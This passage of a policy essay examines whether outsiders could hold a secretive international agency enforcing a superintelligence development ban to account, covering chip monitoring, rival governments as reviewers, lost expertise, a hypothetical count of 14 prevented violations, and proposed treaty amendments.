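### Whether costs alone could settle the matter

A legislature can close an agency without knowing whether it works, for instance because the agency broke the law. It can also decide that the agency costs more than its benefits could be worth, but that case is hard to make against a ban meant to prevent human extinction. If the ban lowered the chance of extinction by only 0.1 percentage points, it would save, on average, about eight million of the eight billion people alive, and almost any budget would seem small in comparison.

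Critics could still argue from the harm of delay, as Bostrom (2026) does in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The paper compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", and concludes that people alive today should often accept even a high chance of catastrophe. A critic who agreed could take the harm of delay into account without seeing the agency's files, but would still need some estimate of the chance of catastrophe to weigh against it. The paper's preface also cautions that the analysis leaves out the impersonal goal of minimising existential risk. Premise 1 therefore mostly holds, though reviewers also need evidence of the harm the ban does, and the agency would not be the only source of that evidence.

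### Public evidence on chips and models

The claim that the agency would hold most of the evidence (premise 2) is weakest when a ban begins. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, points out that companies often announce where their big data centres are. One H100 chip uses about as much power as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. Scher also estimates, more speculatively, that about three factories make the main processors for AI chips. Outsiders could combine factory output, company accounts and electricity use to estimate how many chips exist and where most of them are. They could also keep testing older models, many of which anyone can download.

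These methods would reveal a large breach of the ban but probably miss a small one. By the draft's figures, 16 H100 chips need about two years to perform the $10^{24}$ operations at which the prohibition starts, so 1,000 chips would need about 12 days. If ten million such chips existed, an outside estimate would have to be accurate to within 0.01% to show that 1,000 were missing. Governments would update their registers of large chip clusters every 90 days and send them to the treaty's technical body, but the draft doesn't require anyone to publish them.

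Public knowledge about AI models would also go out of date. The technical body could test models trained under the ban, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the details of those tests as "secret by default". The Director-General could release them if he judged that doing so might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Read literally, the clause lets him publish the details of a frightening result but gives him little ground for publishing those of a reassuring one. Scher and colleagues may not have intended this, and the technical body could still share summaries. But outsiders who relied on the released details would probably overestimate the danger.

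Outsiders could therefore assess the danger fairly well in the first years of a ban, but much less well after ten years. At any stage, they would know little about how many violations the inspectors had missed.

### Rival governments as reviewers

Some people independent of the agency would see its evidence. Under the draft, the American and Chinese governments would see everything the technical body had, and their intelligence officers would not rely on that body for pay or promotions.

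They would also have a strong reason to look for cheating. In the model from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leading developer can pause alone for about 12 months before a follower that starts six months behind overtakes it. That figure depends largely on the model's assumptions about catching up, but even if it is only roughly right, it would worry a government that kept to the agreement while its rival secretly carried on.

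This is good evidence against premise 3 on cheating. It is weaker evidence on whether the ban is still needed, because the two governments could watch each other without asking that question. Both might also want to keep the technical body. The draft requires their joint approval for transfers of chip-making equipment between member countries, so either could use the rule to hold back a competitor's industry. A government that learned of a missed violation might say nothing, to protect its source or to keep the agreement from collapsing. These motives seem likely enough for reviewers to allow for, though Scher and colleagues do not discuss them.

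If Washington and Beijing disagreed publicly about how well inspections were working, outsiders would learn something even without seeing the evidence. Outsiders would learn less if the two governments agreed, since the agreement might reflect a shared interest. Countries without a vote on the Council would make better critics because they would be subject to the restrictions without controlling them, but the Council would choose which of these countries saw sensitive information. A purely American department, such as the one Sanders and Casar propose, would include no rival government, so premise 3 is more plausible there.

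### Expertise under a research ban

Suppose the committee at a ten-year review wants to know whether the limit of $10^{24}$ operations still makes sense. The answer depends on how far the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen. Before the ban, it was falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued in secret for ten years, a capability that took $10^{24}$ operations at the start would take about $1.7 \times 10^{19}$, which 16 H100 chips could perform in about 18 minutes, and inspecting data centres would no longer prevent much. If the ban slowed the annual fall to a factor of 1.2, the same capability would take about $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or four months on those chips. The limits would then need tightening but would still do some good.

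Independent researchers worked out the historical figure from published models. They could not easily repeat this under a ban, because there would be few new models to study and the draft prohibits publishing or teaching the methods that matter most.

The people able to make such an estimate would also become scarcer. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and they count this as an advantage because a small group is easier to monitor. But a small group also makes outside review harder. Suppose 5,000 people know how to build leading models when the ban starts, nobody trains successors, and each year a tenth of those remaining retire, change fields or fall out of date. After ten years, about 1,740 are left. If the technical body and the two governments employ 1,000 of them, that leaves about 740 in the rest of the world.

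Nora Belrose goes further in her 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*. She expects that even AI safety research would stagnate during a pause, and that plausible but false theories would become orthodox because nobody could test them on new systems. If she is right, the reviewers and the agency might share the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they were correct.

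The draft contains a partial answer because it allows application research and small training runs. Universities would go on teaching much of the underlying mathematics and programming and could still train small models. The largest chip cluster allowed outside a monitored facility is about the size MIRI expects a well-funded university laboratory to own. The technical body could also authorise larger training runs for safety evaluations, including runs above the main limit.

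Safety research would preserve some expertise, but perhaps not the kind the committee needs. A researcher who studies why an existing model deceives its users does not necessarily know how much it would cost to train a more dangerous one. The Director-General would decide which larger projects counted as safe, so his critics would need his permission to do some of the research behind their criticism.

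The boundary could also move. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page on the website of the pro-ban book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that researchers might discover more efficient training methods by studying existing models closely. If that happened, officials would have a reason to restrict some safety research too.

Governments could pay former AI researchers to stay in permitted fields. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work. Paying AI researchers this way would preserve their skills, but those who lived on the coalition's grants would be less independent of it. Premise 4 seems right about the people who could estimate the cost of training a forbidden model, but exaggerated about AI expertise in general.

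### When neither side can prove its case

The premises support a narrower conclusion than the pessimist's. Outsiders could probably show that some restrictions were too broad or that the agency wasted money, but they would struggle to show that the danger had passed, and the agency's outside supporters would have just as much trouble showing that it remained. The result would then depend on the default, which under the draft is that the ban continues. Any amendment needs the consent of both the United States and China.

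Even so, either government could leave with 12 months' notice, with or without a good reason, so the agency could end for bad reasons as easily as it could survive for them.

Continuing the ban by default may be the right policy. Governments that wrongly keep a ban can repeal it later, but if they wrongly repeal it and someone builds a superintelligence that nobody can control, they can't undo that. If wrongful repeal would be 99 times as bad as three needless years of prohibition, keeping the ban until the next review is better whenever the chance that the danger persists is above 1 percent.

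But this calculation holds only if three more years would remove the danger or teach the reviewers enough to avoid the mistake. If nothing changes, they face the same choice at the next review. Over 60 years, a needless ban would do 20 times as much harm as over three, and keeping the ban would be worthwhile only if the chance that the danger persists was above about 17 percent. The argument for waiting therefore depends on learning something in the meantime, which secrecy makes harder for everyone outside the agency.

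The ban might also do irreversible harm. Belrose fears that the global bodies needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence would be worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. They suggest that narrow powers and transparency would reduce the risk of abuse. Their reply supports starting a ban more strongly than it supports keeping a secretive agency for decades, since the draft contains few of the transparency measures they recommend.

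Supporters of a ban don't claim that it could safely last forever. The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies argues that research would probably continue to leak through and that some rogue group might eventually get round the rules. The website proposes using the time to make human researchers more intelligent through biotechnology. If it is right about the leaks, then without outside review of the agency, the public could go on trusting a ban that was slowly failing.

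Secrecy could also lead to the closure of an agency that deserved to survive. Voters would see closed laboratories and ten years without a disaster, while the agency's best evidence stayed secret. An agency in trouble would normally want to release favourable evidence, so its silence would look suspicious. But the most convincing proof of AI's danger might be a method that let a small group train a forbidden model, and publishing it would make the method available to anyone. Officials could describe the evidence in general terms, but people who distrusted them would have little reason to believe the description.

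### Fourteen prevented violations

Suppose the technical body reports at the ten-year review that it has prevented 14 violations, and that the details are classified. A reviewer can't interpret that number without knowing much more.

| What the reviewer must find out | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What counts as a violation, and whether the definition changed | The draft presumes that unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a laboratory that miscounted its operations could appear beside a secret state project |
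| Who was responsible | Fourteen runs by one careless firm are a smaller problem than runs by 14 governments |
| How far each case had gone | A plan, a hoard of chips and a half-trained model are very different dangers |
| What would have happened anyway | The developer might have given up, or the police might have stopped it |
| How the agency found out | If informants reported 13 of the cases, the expensive monitoring of chips has shown little |
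| When the cases happened | A cluster in the early years could mean that the threat faded or that detection did |
| How many cases the agency missed | If it catches 90 percent of violations, it missed about two; if it catches 10 percent, it missed about 126 |
| How often it accused someone wrongly | False accusations impose costs and may inflate the total |

Suppose a cleared reviewer reads the files. Six cases are companies that reported their training runs late. Four are university groups that crossed the lower limit by mistake. Two are firms that kept unregistered chips but trained nothing, and one is a start-up that modified an old model more than the rules allowed. The last case, which an engineer reported, is a government-backed project months from finishing a model far above the limit.

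The agency's figure would be true but badly misleading. Still, stopping the government project might justify the agency's whole budget, so the reviewer shouldn't conclude that the agency is useless. She would have to ask whether the monitoring system would have caught the project if the engineer had kept quiet, and whether the engineer would have reported it to anyone if the agency hadn't existed.

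Humanity's survival for ten years would suggest that no missed case had produced an uncontrollable superintelligence, but it would not show how many cases the agency had missed or how close any of them had come.

### Amending the draft

Scher and colleagues propose none of the changes discussed here. The claims about what each change would reveal or put at risk are inferences from the wording of their articles. Negotiators might find other ways to do the same thing.

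The easiest change would be for the technical body to publish statistics three years late, giving the number of violations by type, size and means of detection, along with every definition it had used. At the ten-year review, the public would have figures for the first seven years and would see that most of the cases in that period were minor. The missing three years would be a serious gap in a field that changes so fast. With only 14 cases, someone could also match an entry to a data centre that had suddenly closed and work out who had informed on it. Broad categories would reduce that risk.

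The confidentiality rules in Articles IX and X would both need changing, and Article X would need a duty to publish totals. If the technical body also published results from data centres it had inspected at random, outsiders could estimate how many violations it missed at registered sites, though not at hidden ones.

A separate threat assessor would judge how dangerous a successful violation would be, a question the 14 cases leave open. It would receive the results of the technical body's model tests and publish its own estimate of how quickly training was becoming cheaper, including its confidence and any dissent. A thorough assessor, however, might have to invent the methods the ban was meant to suppress. It could avoid this by using only existing models and the technical body's data, but its estimate would then be less independent.

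Article XIII would have to give the assessor access to the tests, which only the technical body's officials now conduct. Article IV would have to let the assessor run its own evaluations without asking the Director-General. Article III requires Council members to fund the regular budget, so the assessor would need separate funding, perhaps from countries without a vote.

Only a panel with security clearances could tell the public what was in the files. Like the American privacy board in 2014, it would read each case and assess what difference the agency had made. It could then report that one of the 14 cases was serious and that an informant, rather than chip monitoring, had exposed it. Even that might endanger the engineer, so the panel would need a short list of details it could never publish. It would also have to say how many files it had not seen, because a government that supplied intelligence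 might refuse to let the panel see it.

The panel would need an exception to the confidentiality rules in Article X and the same full access that the article gives to the United States and China. Article III would have to protect the panel's members from dismissal and its verdict from the Council's veto. Without those protections, the two governments could suppress a finding that embarrassed them both.

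Putting the burden of proof on the agency would give it a reason to cooperate with the panel. Belrose thinks the burden belongs to supporters of a moratorium, because governments don't pause most new technologies. The draft leans toward the opposite view, since its suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions would require evidence that AI had become safe.

It may be better to divide the burden of proof. The agency should have to prove claims about its own work, such as the 14 violations, because it holds the files. Those who want repeal should have to show that the danger has fallen, since a mistake about that could be irreversible, but this would be fair only if the agency gave them the evidence. An agency under pressure to show results might count more late reports as violations, while an honest one that deterred nearly everybody would have few violations to cite. Article XIV would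 need to set these standards for the review conferences held every three years. Reviewers would also have to set aside the presumption in Article II that unauthorised training aims at superintelligence, because otherwise the agency could rely on it instead of proving that part of its case.

The most forceful change would be to replace the unlimited duration in Article XV with a ten-year term, so that the agreement expired unless renewed. Both governments would then have to defend renewal openly, though they could still renew without releasing anything about the 14 cases. If renewal required both governments' consent, the veto that now lets either one keep the ban in place would let either one end it by refusing to vote, perhaps because of a trade dispute.

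A sudden end to an agreement could itself be dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports a warning from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that computing power left unused under an agreement could lead to very fast AI progress once it ended. In the paper's own model of a single laboratory, a 12-month pause at the start of the scenario adds 0.028 to a measure of accumulated risk while the laboratory waits, but reduces it by 0.201 afterwards, because the laboratory has more computing power and spends less time at dangerous levels. A pause that starts after about month 13 adds more risk than it removes. These figures assume that risk rises only in proportion to speed and can't be used to predict what would happen after a ten-year treaty, but they suggest that ending a pause needs as much planning as starting one.

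The draft requires a country that withdraws to give up or disable its large chip clusters. If the whole agreement expired, no country would have that duty, and all of them could start large training runs on the same day. Article XV would therefore need a gradual phase-out as well as an end date. Governments could raise the limit on training in steps and lower it again if tests went badly, though they could not easily recall models already copied. They should probably release research on cheaper training last, because they could not take it back once scientists had learned it.

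Governments could also let the prohibition expire but keep the chip registers and inspectors. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes a strong case for having the option to slow AI down, which it calls "building the brakes", but treats whether restraint is feasible and desirable in practice as the hard questions. Keeping the inspectors would make a mistaken repeal easier to correct. But it would also preserve much of the agency that the review was meant to consider closing, so the inspectors would need their own expiry date.
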